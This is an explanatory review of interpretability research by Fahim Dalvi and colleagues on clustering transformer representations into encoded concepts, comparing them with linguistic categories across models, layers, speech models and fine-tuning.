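# Fahim Dalvi's work on encoded concepts and how fine-tuning changes them

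## What is an encoded concept, and how is one found?

An encoded concept is a group of words that a language model represents in similar ways. To find these groups, researchers collect the lists of numbers that the model computes for the words in many sentences, then group the lists that are close to one another into clusters. They do not specify in advance what kinds of words to look for. One cluster may contain past-tense verbs, another may contain the names of places in Germany, and a third may contain words that no reader can see a connection between.

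In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha, published two studies based on this idea. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) examined seven general-purpose models. They asked whether the clusters follow known linguistic properties such as word form and meaning, which properties dominate, and whether the models also form groupings outside linguists' categories. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared models before and after further training for a single task, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones. They asked how closely the two versions' clusters still match, what happens to the linguistic groupings, and where knowledge of the task appears.

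Fahim Dalvi is the third author of both studies. QCRI's *What is NeuroX?*, the home page of the group's project, lists Dalvi as a senior software engineer, and HBKU, QCRI's parent university, lists computer science degrees from Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar and from Stanford. The clustering method used in both studies comes from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, published earlier the same year, with Dalvi and Abdul Rafae Khan as joint first authors. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried the method on Google's model BERT and asked people to judge the results. Dalvi is also the lead author of NeuroX, the software that extracts the numbers from the models.

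Sajjad and colleagues write that understanding the inner workings of language models matters for fairness, robustness, reliability and control. Durrani and colleagues cite fairness and trust in models used in the real world, and the BERT paper adds accountability and ethical decision-making.

### Representations, and why the authors left probes aside

All the models in these studies are transformers, which process text in successive steps called layers. The base versions have an embedding layer, which looks up a starting list of numbers for each piece of text, and 12 further layers, each of which adjusts the lists using the rest of the sentence. The list that a layer produces for one word in one sentence is that word's representation at that layer. In most of these models, it has 768 numbers. The surrounding words affect the representation, so "bank" has a different one in a sentence about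 rivers than in a sentence about loans. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions, called the latent space in these studies.

A model first learns its representations in pre-training, a long period of general training on large amounts of text. BERT learns mainly by predicting masked words. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, which also changes its representations. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

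Researchers usually study representations with a probe. A researcher picks a property, such as part of speech, gathers words labeled for it, and trains a small classifier to predict each word's label using only a layer's representation of the word. If the classifier does well, the researcher concludes that the layer encodes the property.

Dalvi and colleagues object that a probe can find only what someone chose to look for. A probe for nouns and verbs misses any other grouping, and choosing the categories introduces human bias. Given enough examples, a probe can also learn for itself which words are nouns, so its score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model encodes. Durrani and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to look for structure without trained classifiers. Clustering avoids the problem but requires other choices (which words to include, how to measure distance,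 how many clusters to make), and Sajjad and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

### From sentences to clusters

The procedure starts with text, which for the BERT study was 250,000 random sentences (about 5 million words) from a collection of 2018 news. Because clustering needs a lot of memory, the study kept only about 210,000 word occurrences, dropping words that appear only once, words that appear more than ten times, and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Sajjad and colleagues used the same news collection but kept only words that occur at least ten times, and at most ten occurrences of each, which left 25,000 distinct words in ten contexts each. The fine-tuning study used the task's own training data and ran it through both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so that both produced points for the same words.

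A model's tokenizer splits words into pieces. BERT's splits "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s", while GPT-2's splits it into "M", "aur", "it" and "ians". Each layer therefore produces a list of numbers for each piece, and the BERT study averages the lists for a word's pieces to get one representation per word.

NeuroX handles the extraction. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, a tool for studying single neurons, which are single positions in the list of numbers. A user could rank neurons by importance, switch some off to measure how much the model got worse, or change their values while the model ran, for example to make a translation system output a desired grammatical gender. That version worked with one machine translation library. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes a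 redesigned version for transformer models in general. When a word is split into pieces, it represents the word by the first piece, the last piece or the average of the pieces. It also trains probes, which the group still uses, and can check whether a probe has merely memorised its examples.

Next comes the clustering, separately for each layer. The algorithm is agglomerative: every word occurrence begins as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until a preset number K remains. Ward's criterion decides which two. It looks at the total spread, meaning the sum of the squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster, and picks the merger that increases this total least. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hierarchical Clustering* (2008), a set of lecture notes, gives the increase for two clusters with a and b points whose means lie a distance d apart:

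cost of merging = (a × b) / (a + b) × d²

Four points in a plane illustrate the algorithm: (0,0), (0,2), (6,0) and (6,2). Each point starts as its own cluster, so a and b are both 1 and the first factor is 1/2. Merging (0,0) with (0,2), which are 2 apart, gives a value of 1/2 × 4 = 2, while merging (0,0) with (6,0) gives 1/2 × 36 = 18. The algorithm chooses the merger with the lowest value, so it joins the two points on the left and then the two on the right, which also have a value of 2. This leaves two clusters of two points, with means at (0,1) and (6,1). Merging them would give (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) × 36 = 36. With K set to 2, the algorithm stops before that step and returns the two pairs of nearby points.

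The mergers form a tree, so each cluster has a sibling, the cluster it would have merged with had the process continued. The algorithm never undoes a merger, even when it later turns out that another choice would have given tighter clusters. The authors set K by trial, at 1,000 for the two studies of base models and 600 for the study of fine-tuning. The average cluster in the BERT study therefore holds about 210 word occurrences.

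Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as a concept only if a person could see what its words had in common. Sajjad and colleagues dropped that condition and defined an encoded concept as any cluster of representations. In both later studies, every layer therefore has exactly K encoded concepts, including those that no one can interpret.

### Matching clusters to known categories

There are a thousand clusters per layer, in 13 layers and seven models, which is too many to read. Sajjad and colleagues therefore compared them automatically with human-defined concepts, which are categories fixed beforehand, such as parts of speech, suffixes, capital letters, and word senses from the dictionary-like database WordNet. To label the words for this comparison, they looked up the WordNet categories. Parts of speech and similar categories depend on the sentence, so they trained a tagger on hand-labelled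 text and used it to label the news data. Their part-of-speech tagger was 96.7% accurate, so some of the mismatches inside a cluster come from the tagger.

The alignment function then computes the share of a cluster's words that carry a given label, and the cluster matches the label if that share reaches a threshold. For example, if 18 of a cluster's 20 words are past-tense verbs, the share is 90%. The cluster aligns with the category of past-tense verbs under the 90% threshold that Sajjad and colleagues use, but not under the 95% threshold that Durrani and colleagues use, which would require 19 such verbs.

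The formula, as Sajjad and colleagues printed it, contains a slip. It divides the number of shared words by J, which they define as the total number of words in the human-defined concept. If the news text contained 2,000 different past-tense verbs, a cluster of 20 words, all past-tense verbs, would score 20/2,000, or 1%. Almost nothing would align, because only a category small enough for nearly all its words to fit in one cluster, such as the months of the year, could pass.

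The authors' other statements show that they meant the size of the cluster. The BERT paper counts a match when 90% of the cluster's tokens carry the label. In an appendix, Sajjad and colleagues say that a cluster of "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives. Durrani and colleagues restate the formula with J as the number of words in the first of the two concepts being compared, and a footnote on task labels confirms that they calculate the share out of the words in the encoded concept.

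So the function measures how pure a cluster is, not how much of a category it captures. Dozens of clusters can align with "past-tense verb" at once, each holding a few of the verbs. Very small clusters also pass too easily, as the "good" and "great" case shows, so Durrani and colleagues consider only concepts with more than five distinct words. The BERT study counts word occurrences, while Sajjad and colleagues' formula counts distinct words, so a cluster in which one word appears many times could pass on one count and fail on the other.

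Durrani and colleagues use the same function to compare clusters of a fine-tuned model with clusters of its base model and with task-specific concepts. A task-specific concept consists of the word occurrences from sentences with one task label, for example all those from positive sentences.

### Do the clusters mean anything to people?

An automatic match shows that a cluster fits an existing category, but not whether the cluster makes sense to a reader. The best evidence on that is the annotation study in the BERT paper. Dalvi and colleagues randomly selected 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences in which the words occurred, and were asked whether it was meaningful. They could answer yes, no or "don't know", and if they answered yes, they named the cluster. A final step settled disagreements.

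Annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They also looked at 187 pairs of sibling clusters and found that 142 of them, about three quarters, would form a meaningful larger group, which suggests that the tree of mergers is also somewhat meaningful.

The result supports the claim that most clusters in this layer are interpretable, but it does not fix the share at 87% to within a few points. Annotators agreed 91.7% of the time on the first question, but two people who each said yes 87% of the time at random would agree in about 78% of cases. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this substantial by the customary scale. However, the appendix shows that each annotator was compared with the final settled answer, not with the other annotators. Since the annotators' own answers helped determine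 that final answer, the kappa probably overstates how well they agreed with one another. The test was also lenient, because any similarity in meaning, grammar or spelling counted. All the groups shown came from BERT, with no random sets of words to test how often annotators find a pattern in noise.

The annotators produced 174 different labels, of which 152 concern meaning, 11 spelling, 10 word form and one position in the sentence. (An appendix gives the total as 183.) Most labels concern meaning partly because annotators were instructed to prioritize semantics when naming a cluster.

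The clusters reveal distinctions that a fixed list of categories would miss. For example, two sibling clusters both consist of decimal numbers, which a part-of-speech tagger labels "cardinal number", but one contains percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and the other contains sums of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". A probe for cardinal numbers would not have shown that BERT's representations separate these two uses.

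A second case bears on fairness. One cluster groups "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a headline that praises welfare staff for good housekeeping after they uncovered a benefits error, although the headline doesn't indicate anyone's sex. Dalvi and his coauthors conclude that BERT learned the association with women from its training text. That is plausible for the cluster as a whole, though "housekeeping" may be there simply because it resembles "housekeeper". Personal names were similarly grouped by region of origin, even where the sentence gave no clue to it, and the researchers warn that a system for judging loan applications should not rely on the background of an applicant's name.

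The group built a larger resource, BERT ConceptNet, from the labelled clusters. They first tried assigning each new word occurrence to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this worked badly because the clusters have irregular shapes. They then trained a classifier on the annotated clusters. It reached a precision of 75% on held-out data, and they kept only the assignments in which its confidence exceeded 0.97. Applying it to 2 million further sentences yielded 997,195 labelled occurrences. The classifier therefore assigned nearly all the words in the resource to clusters that people had named. The BERT paper reports three annotators, whereas *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022), which describes the annotation platform, reports six linguists.

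In a preliminary experiment with NeuroX, Dalvi and colleagues used the dataset to look for neurons tied to a narrow category. They needed 19 neurons to pick out names that the annotators had labelled as Muslim, compared with 74 for the broad category "person". The two sets of examples came from different sources, so the narrower category may not be the only reason for the gap. The dataset has since grown, and QCRI's *What is this Dataset?* now lists 219 concepts and 1.7 million labelled words.

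## Which concepts do pre-trained models encode, and how do they change from layer to layer?

The annotators in the BERT study judged clusters from one layer of one model. The automatic alignment test let Sajjad and colleagues cover every layer of seven models. The five monolingual models are cased BERT (which distinguishes "Apple" from "apple"), uncased BERT (which does not), RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. The other two, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, were trained on text in many languages. The researchers ran all seven on the same English news sentences, using 1,000 clusters per layer and a 90% threshold for a match.

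The categories fall into four groups. The first is lexical and concerns spelling. An n-gram here is any string of letters that words share, so every suffix is also an n-gram. The second covers parts of speech and semantic tags, which sort words by the kind of meaning they have in a sentence. The third covers syntax, or a word's place in the structure of its sentence. The fourth consists of two word lists, WordNet and LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which groups words into categories that researchers use to study personality and health.

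| Group | Category | Example | Clusters that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | N-gram | words containing "ace" | up to 48% |
| Lexical | Suffix | words ending in "-ed" | 1–25% |
| Lexical | Casing | words with a capital first letter | 7–11% |
| Morphology and semantics | Part of speech | past-tense verbs | 13–26% |
| Morphology and semantics | Semantic tag | political entities, such as "Paris" and "Japan" | 7–16% |
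| Syntax | Chunk | words that begin a noun phrase | up to 7% |
| Syntax | CCG supertag | "in", as used in "in the US" | up to 14% |
| Word lists | WordNet | words for motion | 11–21% |
| Word lists | LIWC | words about religion | 5–16% |

A CCG supertag describes what a word combines with. In "in the US", the word "in" takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase with it. The shares in the table are averages over a model's layers, and the ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The shares cannot be added together because one cluster can match several categories. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found a BERT cluster of words that end in "-est" and are also superlative adjectives. Prefixes and a word's position at the start or end of a sentence matched less than 1% of clusters.

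The authors conclude from the low figures for syntax that the models do not follow the syntactic hierarchy built into these tags. The tags themselves may partly explain the low figures. Chunk labels separate the first word of a phrase from the words after it, so "dogs" has one label in "dogs bark" and another in "the dogs bark". A cluster of plural nouns would mix the two labels and could fall below the 90% threshold even if the model had grouped the nouns well.

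### Why the multilingual models score highest

The next table gives the share of each model's clusters that match at least one category, then the shares for parts of speech and semantic tags alone. For the "broad" columns, Sajjad and colleagues merged related tags, for example combining six verb tags into one.

| Model | Any category | Any category (broad) | Part of speech | Part of speech (broad) | Semantic tag |
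|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% | 10% |
| BERT-cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% | 7% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% | 10% |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% | 9% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% | 9% |
| mBERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% | 16% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% | 11% |

Much of XLM-R's lead comes from spelling, although Sajjad and colleagues write that training on several languages causes a model to learn more linguistic properties. A multilingual vocabulary covers many languages, so it contains many short strings of letters and splits English words into more pieces. On the news sample, mBERT's tokenizer produced 13% more pieces than BERT-cased's. Words that share a piece have partly the same initial representation, and the early layers place them close together. Suffixes match 25% of XLM-R's clusters but only 1%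 of BERT-cased's. The overall score counts a cluster of words that merely share the letters "ace" as much as a cluster of past-tense verbs.

XLM-R is 21 points ahead of ALBERT, the highest-scoring monolingual model, overall, but its lead is much smaller on categories that depend less on spelling. It is one point ahead of RoBERTa and XLNet on semantic tags, and four points ahead of RoBERTa and BERT-uncased on broad part-of-speech tags. The case for mBERT is better, since it leads by more on both. Even part-of-speech matches can be partly due to spelling, because a cluster of words that share the ending "-ed" will consist mostly of verbs.

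Sajjad and colleagues also guess, more generally, that a model learns more of the nuances of language when its training task is harder. Multilingual models have to learn many languages at once, and BERT-uncased has to learn without the clues that capital letters provide. They cite earlier work on translation systems, whose representations contained more linguistic knowledge when the language pair was more complex. But the evidence from the two BERT versions is weak. The uncased version leads by three points on parts of speech, and by only one point when the tags are broad. The multilingual models differ from the others in vocabulary and training data as well as in difficulty, so the comparison cannot isolate difficulty as the cause. Sajjad and colleagues ask for more controlled experiments.

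XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, but has the lowest alignment of the seven models, so a high alignment score does not mean a better model.

### From the first layer to the last

In most of the models, clusters based on n-grams and suffixes are most common in the early layers and become rarer with depth, as do clusters that match WordNet and LIWC. Matches with parts of speech, semantic tags and syntax increase with depth and peak around layers 8 to 10, after which the syntactic ones decline. In the last layers, no kind of category consistently has the most matches.

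Sajjad and colleagues explain the pattern by the gradual arrival of context. The WordNet and LIWC labels in the study don't depend on the rest of the sentence, and neither does the embedding layer, so the labels suit that layer well. A word's part of speech can depend on context. "Walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk", but the embedding layer cannot separate the two. Once later layers bring in context, one use can move towards other nouns and the other towards other verbs. They suggest that the pre-training objective shapes the clusters in the last layers, which would explain why familiar categories fit them less well. The drop is smaller in BERT, which keeps most of its part-of-speech and chunk clusters to the end, than in XLNet and mBERT, which lose many of theirs.

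The published curves need some care, because they scale the count for each category. They show where a category is most common, but not which category is largest in a given layer. In mBERT, parts of speech match 38.9% of the clusters in their best layer, or about 389 clusters, while LIWC never matches more than 65. (In BERT-uncased, LIWC reaches 186.)

Casing is a spelling category, but more clusters match it in deeper layers, as with parts of speech. More than 98% of these clusters consist of named entities, such as people and places, so the models are probably grouping the words by meaning, with the shared capital letter as a by-product. In ALBERT, matches vary less from layer to layer than in the other models, and every kind of category is still present in the last layers. ALBERT's layers all share one set of parameters, whereas each layer of the other models has its own.

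In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). For English, accuracy on the base form began between 80% and 100% and fell with depth. A control with random labels indicated that the high early scores came mostly from surface features, which fits the dominance of spelling and fixed word lists in early layers.

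Probe accuracy on inflection, however, stayed near 90% or above in every layer, even the early ones where Sajjad and colleagues found relatively few grammatical clusters. These results are compatible because a probe can use a few directions in the latent space and ignore the rest, and Li and Subramani found that inflection occupies a compact part of that space. Clustering measures distance across all the numbers in a representation, so a property that affects only a few of them has little influence on which words are grouped together. The clusters therefore show which properties dominate the grouping in each layer, but a model can encode a property well before the layer where it dominates.

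The depth at which grammar dominates also depends on the kind of text. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, clustered the representations of three models trained on program code. Spelling was again most prominent in the lower layers, partly because of how the tokenizers split words. But matches with syntactic categories already reached their highest level in the early and middle layers, then held steady or fell. This is likely because symbols such as "==" have much the same role wherever they appear, so a model needs less context to categorize them.

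Sajjad and colleagues checked the layer-wise pattern by repeating the analysis with 600 clusters per layer instead of 1,000, and again with a second sample of news words that occur only two to ten times. The trends largely held, apart from slight differences for WordNet and LIWC, which they attribute to the many proper nouns in the second sample. The checks support the order in which categories rise and fall more than the exact percentages, which depend on the number of clusters because small clusters match more easily. Neither check tested other kinds of text.

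### Clusters that match no category

The share of clusters that match none of the categories ranges from 27.6% in XLM-R to 56.4% in XLNet. Sajjad and colleagues read through these clusters and found that many combine several categories. One contains names of countries and other political entities together with the related adjectives. Another contains past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings, and a third contains these forms of verbs about thinking.

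A cluster of 20 verbs with similar meanings might contain eight past-tense forms, seven base forms and five "-ing" forms. The largest group makes up 40% of the cluster, so the cluster fails the 90% test, although a reader would easily see what the words have in common. If all verb forms counted as one category, the share would be 100% and the cluster would pass.

This is why the authors merged 48 part-of-speech tags into 27 and 73 semantic tags into 15. The overall match rose from 47.2% to 61.5% in BERT-cased and from 72.4% to 81.0% in XLM-R. (The appendix text gives the largest increase as 17 points, for BERT-uncased, but the paper's tables give 13.2 points for that model and a maximum of 14.3, for BERT-cased.) In BERT-cased, part-of-speech matches alone rose 29 points, from 13% to 42%. This is about twice the overall gain, so many of the clusters that newly matched a part of speech had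 already matched something else. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar effect in BERT's final layer, where reducing the parts of speech to nine raised the match from 30% to 50%. Broader categories are easier to match, but the size of the change suggests that the models often group words by coarser grammatical categories than the standard tags.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that a combination of three categories can explain a majority of the clusters. To support this, it counts how many part-of-speech tags are needed to cover 90% of a cluster's words. In BERT-cased, 13% of clusters need one tag, 11% need two and 14% need three, for a total of 38%. The claim holds for only two of the seven models, XLM-R (65%) and mBERT (60%), since the total is no higher than 45% for any of the monolingual models.

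The count may have left out the unaligned clusters. The paper does not say so, but this is the simplest explanation for the totals. The count goes up to six tags, and the figures for all six add up to only 47% in BERT-cased and 70% in XLM-R. Hardly any clusters need exactly six tags, so the missing ones are unlikely to all need seven or more. In every model, the total is within three percentage points of the share of clusters that match some category. If the unaligned clusters were left out, the evidence for mixed categories is the examples and the merged tags, not this count.

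Even a broad tag describes only part of what the words in some clusters have in common. "Verb" applies to every word in the cluster of verb forms, but doesn't show that their meanings are similar. Sajjad and colleagues call such groupings novel concepts and say that explaining them requires richer labels or human annotators.

### Speech models compared with text models

All of these models receive text already divided into words or pieces of words. A speech model receives sound, and the same word sounds different depending on the speaker and the pronunciation. In a blog post, *Paper Accepted at Interspeech 2025!* (2025), Dalvi asked whether models trained only on audio develop conceptual structures similar to those of text models. *From Words to Waves* (Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues, 2025), which Dalvi co-wrote, compared HuBERT, a speech model, with BERT and with two models that handle both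 speech and text, Seamless M4T and SpeechT5.

HuBERT produces a list of numbers for each short slice of sound. To get one representation per word, the researchers averaged the lists between the word's start and end in the recording. They then grouped each layer's representations into 600 clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. The threshold was again 90%, but the new score averages the share of clusters that match a category with the share of categories that match at least one cluster, so its percentages are not comparable with those of 2022.

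In the text encoders of BERT and Seamless M4T, concepts matched linguistic categories from the first layers. Matches with suffixes came early, while those with parts of speech, chunks and semantic tags were strongest in the middle layers. In the speech encoders, matches first appeared in the middle layers and were most frequent in the upper ones. Matches declined in the topmost layers of both kinds of encoder. HuBERT's clusters included names that begin with the "j" sound of "John" and named entities that end in the sound "-ton". When processing text, SpeechT5 had fewer linguistic matches in its deeper layers than BERT. The authors attribute this to its training, which requires a shared encoder to produce similar representations for speech and text.

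Ersoy and colleagues suggest that speech models have less capacity left for grammar and meaning because they must also represent sounds, intonation and differences between speakers. The clusters alone cannot establish that, because they show only that other properties affect the distances between words most, which could be true even of a model that represents meaning well.

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, subtracted information about individual speech sounds from the representations of HuBERT and a similar model, wav2vec 2.0, then trained probes to identify the word. Accuracy remained above 90% in HuBERT's layers 9 and 10. It fell when they removed information about sequences of three sounds, but stayed well above the accuracy of guessing the word from those three sounds. The later layers therefore encode words as more than short strings of sounds,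 although the experiment does not show whether they encode meaning.

In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) searched wav2vec 2.0's latent space for the directions that best separate nine groups of words related in meaning, such as vegetables and emotions. The groups formed clusters along those directions, most clearly in layer 7, even though sound dominates the space as a whole. With only 117 words and 768 numbers per word, such a search can easily find separations, so the result is suggestive at best. But it fits the idea that speech models hold some information about meaning that ordinary clustering would miss.

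Ersoy and colleagues also examined larger versions of BERT and HuBERT after training them to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They converted the reviews to synthetic speech for HuBERT. In both models, clusters made up almost entirely of words from one class of review appeared in the final layers. BERT had a fairly even mix of positive and negative clusters, while HuBERT's were mostly positive. HuBERT was also less accurate on negative reviews, classifying 87.5% correctly against BERT's 93.2%, but the two were close on positive reviews, at 93.3% and 95.0%. The researchers suspect that a speech model has to rely more on intonation, which is harder to interpret than explicit negative words. Synthetic speech may have little of the intonation people use when complaining, so the gap could be different for natural recordings.

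## What happens to these concepts when a model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning replaces most of the clusters in a model's upper layers and preserves more of those in the lower layers. Durrani and colleagues tested this with BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT, fine-tuning each model separately for three tasks. For sentiment analysis (the SST-2 dataset), the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For natural language inference (MNLI), it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For hate speech detection, it separates toxic posts from non-toxic ones.

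The researchers compared the fine-tuned model's clusters with the base model's clusters, linguistic categories and the task's labels, using 600 clusters per layer and a 95% threshold. Two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters did not give a usable number. One gave so many clusters that a large number held fewer than five words, and the other gave ten in total. Using 1,000 clusters instead of 600 gave the same patterns.

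### How much of the base model remains

After a model is fine-tuned for sentiment, the overlap between its clusters and the base model's shrinks with depth and almost disappears in the top layers. In the embedding layer, 52% of clusters match in BERT, 46% in XLM-R and 38% in ALBERT. Some clusters from the higher layers of base XLM-R reappear in lower layers after fine-tuning, which suggests that task knowledge has displaced them. ALBERT overlaps with its base model only in the first two or three layers. Because its layers share parameters, training cannot adjust the top layers for the task without also changing the layers below.

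Durrani and colleagues conclude that every layer changes substantially, since even the lower layers match only in part. But a 95% match is a strict test. Their appendix compares the layers within each base model and finds an overlap of up to 40% through layer 5 and less than 10% in the higher layers. Clusters near the top therefore differ greatly from layer to layer even without fine-tuning. A small shift in a few distances can also change many later merges in the clustering.

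A measure that doesn't use clusters shows much less change near the input. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues took 5,000 words and word pieces, calculated how similar each pair was in base BERT and in a fine-tuned version, and correlated the two sets. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the lowest layers had hardly changed, and the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84. They did not test sentiment, but their result suggests the cluster comparison exaggerates the changes in the lower layers.

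Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes representations much more for text like the training data than for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Durrani and colleagues clustered the task's own training sentences, so their figures come from the kind of text that fine-tuning affects most.

### Linguistic clusters retreat to the lower layers

Training for sentiment reduced the share of clusters that match a part of speech from 17.6% to 11.2% in BERT and from 20.6% to 15.1% in XLM-R, counting all layers together. The other linguistic categories declined too, most of all in ALBERT:

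| Model | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5% → 17.0% | 27.3% → 21.4% | 20.6% → 15.1% |
| XLM-R | 22.6% → 18.0% | 22.1% → 19.9% | 17.9% → 15.2% |
| ALBERT | 27.3% → 5.3% | 32.6% → 8.2% | 25.6% → 4.1% |

The starting figures can't be compared with those from the news sentences in the earlier study, where at most 7% of any model's clusters matched chunks, because the text, the selection of words and the number of clusters all differ. Only the change from the base model to the fine-tuned model is informative.

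The loss is concentrated in the higher layers, which the averages don't show. In the base models, clusters that match parts of speech are spread across the layers. After fine-tuning for sentiment, they remain in the lower and middle layers, but their share drops below 5% in BERT's last layers, and in ALBERT they survive only in the first two layers. Durrani and colleagues found the same pattern for the other two tasks.

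They then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging itself and found the opposite. At most 23% of the clusters in any layer of base BERT matched a part of speech, compared with about 84% after this training. Fine-tuning therefore reorganises the upper layers around the distinctions that the labels require, rather than removing grammar as such. Sentiment labels don't require the model to tell nouns from verbs.

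### Whether the model forgets grammar

A model can lose its grammatical clusters and still keep its knowledge of grammar. Merchant and colleagues trained probes on BERT before and after fine-tuning and found no "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. Their part-of-speech probe scored 97.53 out of 100 on base BERT. The score fell by 0.17 points after fine-tuning on MNLI and by 1.52 after fine-tuning on SQuAD, a question-answering task based on Wikipedia passages. On a BERT with random parameters, it was 13.61 points lower. Across eight linguistic properties and three fine-tuning tasks, the largest drop was 2.90 points.

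One of the three tasks was dependency parsing, identifying the grammatical links between words. Fine-tuning on it raised the model's score for recognising phrases by 4.35 points and lowered its score for relations in meaning by 2.53. As with BERT trained on part-of-speech tagging, the model gained most on properties close to the new task.

Fine-tuning on sentiment lowers probing accuracy more clearly. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested whether a probe could detect that two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, given the average of the sentence's representations. After training on SST-2, the probe's accuracy in layers 7 to 12 fell by 3.2 points in BERT, 4.9 in RoBERTa and 2.7 in ALBERT, but by less than one point in the layers below. The researchers could not tell whether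 fine-tuning had removed the knowledge or only left it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, who also worked on the cluster study, had already found larger losses in some models. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), they trained probes for parts of speech, chunks and semantic tags on each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. After fine-tuning on most tasks, BERT kept its linguistic knowledge up to layer 9, and then accuracy fell. Sentiment was among the tasks that caused the largest drops. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall around layer 5 and eventually dropped by more than 35% and 70% respectively. The loss also depended on the task, with models trained to detect paraphrases or rate the similarity of two sentences keeping more linguistic knowledge in their higher layers.

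The 2021 study also helps explain why BERT lost less. The researchers ranked neurons by how useful they were for identifying parts of speech, then trained a probe on only the least useful 5%. In the base models, the probe was still 94.9% accurate for BERT and 91.2% for XLNet, so the information was highly redundant. After sentiment training, accuracy was 94.2% for BERT but only 35.2% for XLNet.

Removing the top six layers of RoBERTa reduced its accuracy on sentiment classification only from 92.2% to 92.0%, whereas removing the bottom six reduced it to 83.7%. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the loss of linguistic knowledge in the lower layers, although those layers also supply everything else that later processing depends on.

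Probing and clustering both show that fine-tuning affects the top layers most. Their results differ on how much grammar is lost, at least in BERT. After fine-tuning, words in BERT's last layers are no longer grouped by grammar, but a probe can still recover much of the grammatical information.

### Clusters that follow the task's labels

Many of the new clusters in the upper layers are polarity concepts, in which at least 95% of the word occurrences come from sentences with the same label. The words themselves need not express a sentiment, since each occurrence of a word such as "film" counts as positive or negative depending on the label of its sentence. Durrani and colleagues call all other clusters neutral.

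Every cluster in the base models was neutral. After fine-tuning on sentiment or hate speech tasks, polarity concepts appeared in the upper layers of BERT and XLM-R, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. This fits the earlier finding that ALBERT's clusters changed in nearly every layer.

Chance cannot account for many of these clusters. Suppose that half of all word occurrences come from positive sentences, and that a cluster contains ten independent occurrences. To pass the 95% threshold, all ten must have the same label. The probability is:

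2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%

With 600 such clusters in a layer, about one would pass by luck. A cluster of 20 occurrences, which needs 19 to pass, has about a 0.004% chance of passing by luck. Real occurrences are not fully independent, because several can come from one sentence and a word such as "dull" is more common in negative reviews. But the base models processed the same words from the same sentences and produced no polarity concepts, so the choice of words alone cannot explain the fine-tuned models' polarity concepts.

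To some extent, though, we should expect such clusters in any classifier that works, because a model that labels positive and negative sentences differently must represent them differently by the time it reaches its output. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found on five tasks that fine-tuning increases the distances between examples with different labels while largely preserving the rest of their arrangement. Clustering will therefore tend to find single-label groups in the last layers, so their presence there is weak evidence that the model relies on particular words.

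This expectation is not certain to hold. In the standard set-up that Mosbach and colleagues describe, the final classifier uses only the representation of a special marker at the start of the text, so a model could in principle separate the classes at the marker and nowhere else. The presence of polarity concepts shows that information about the label has also spread to the representations of ordinary words.

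Durrani and colleagues found no polarity concepts in their MNLI models, although BERT reached about 83% accuracy on the task in experiments by Merchant and colleagues. They suggest that single words are strong clues to sentiment and hate speech, whereas MNLI depends on the relationship between two sentences. For example, the word "asleep" has no label of its own, because the label for "The dog is asleep" depends on whether the second sentence is "The dog is resting" or "The dog is running". Durrani and colleagues propose a matching function that considers both sentences together, and they suspect that clusters of single words also miss phrases that matter for the task.

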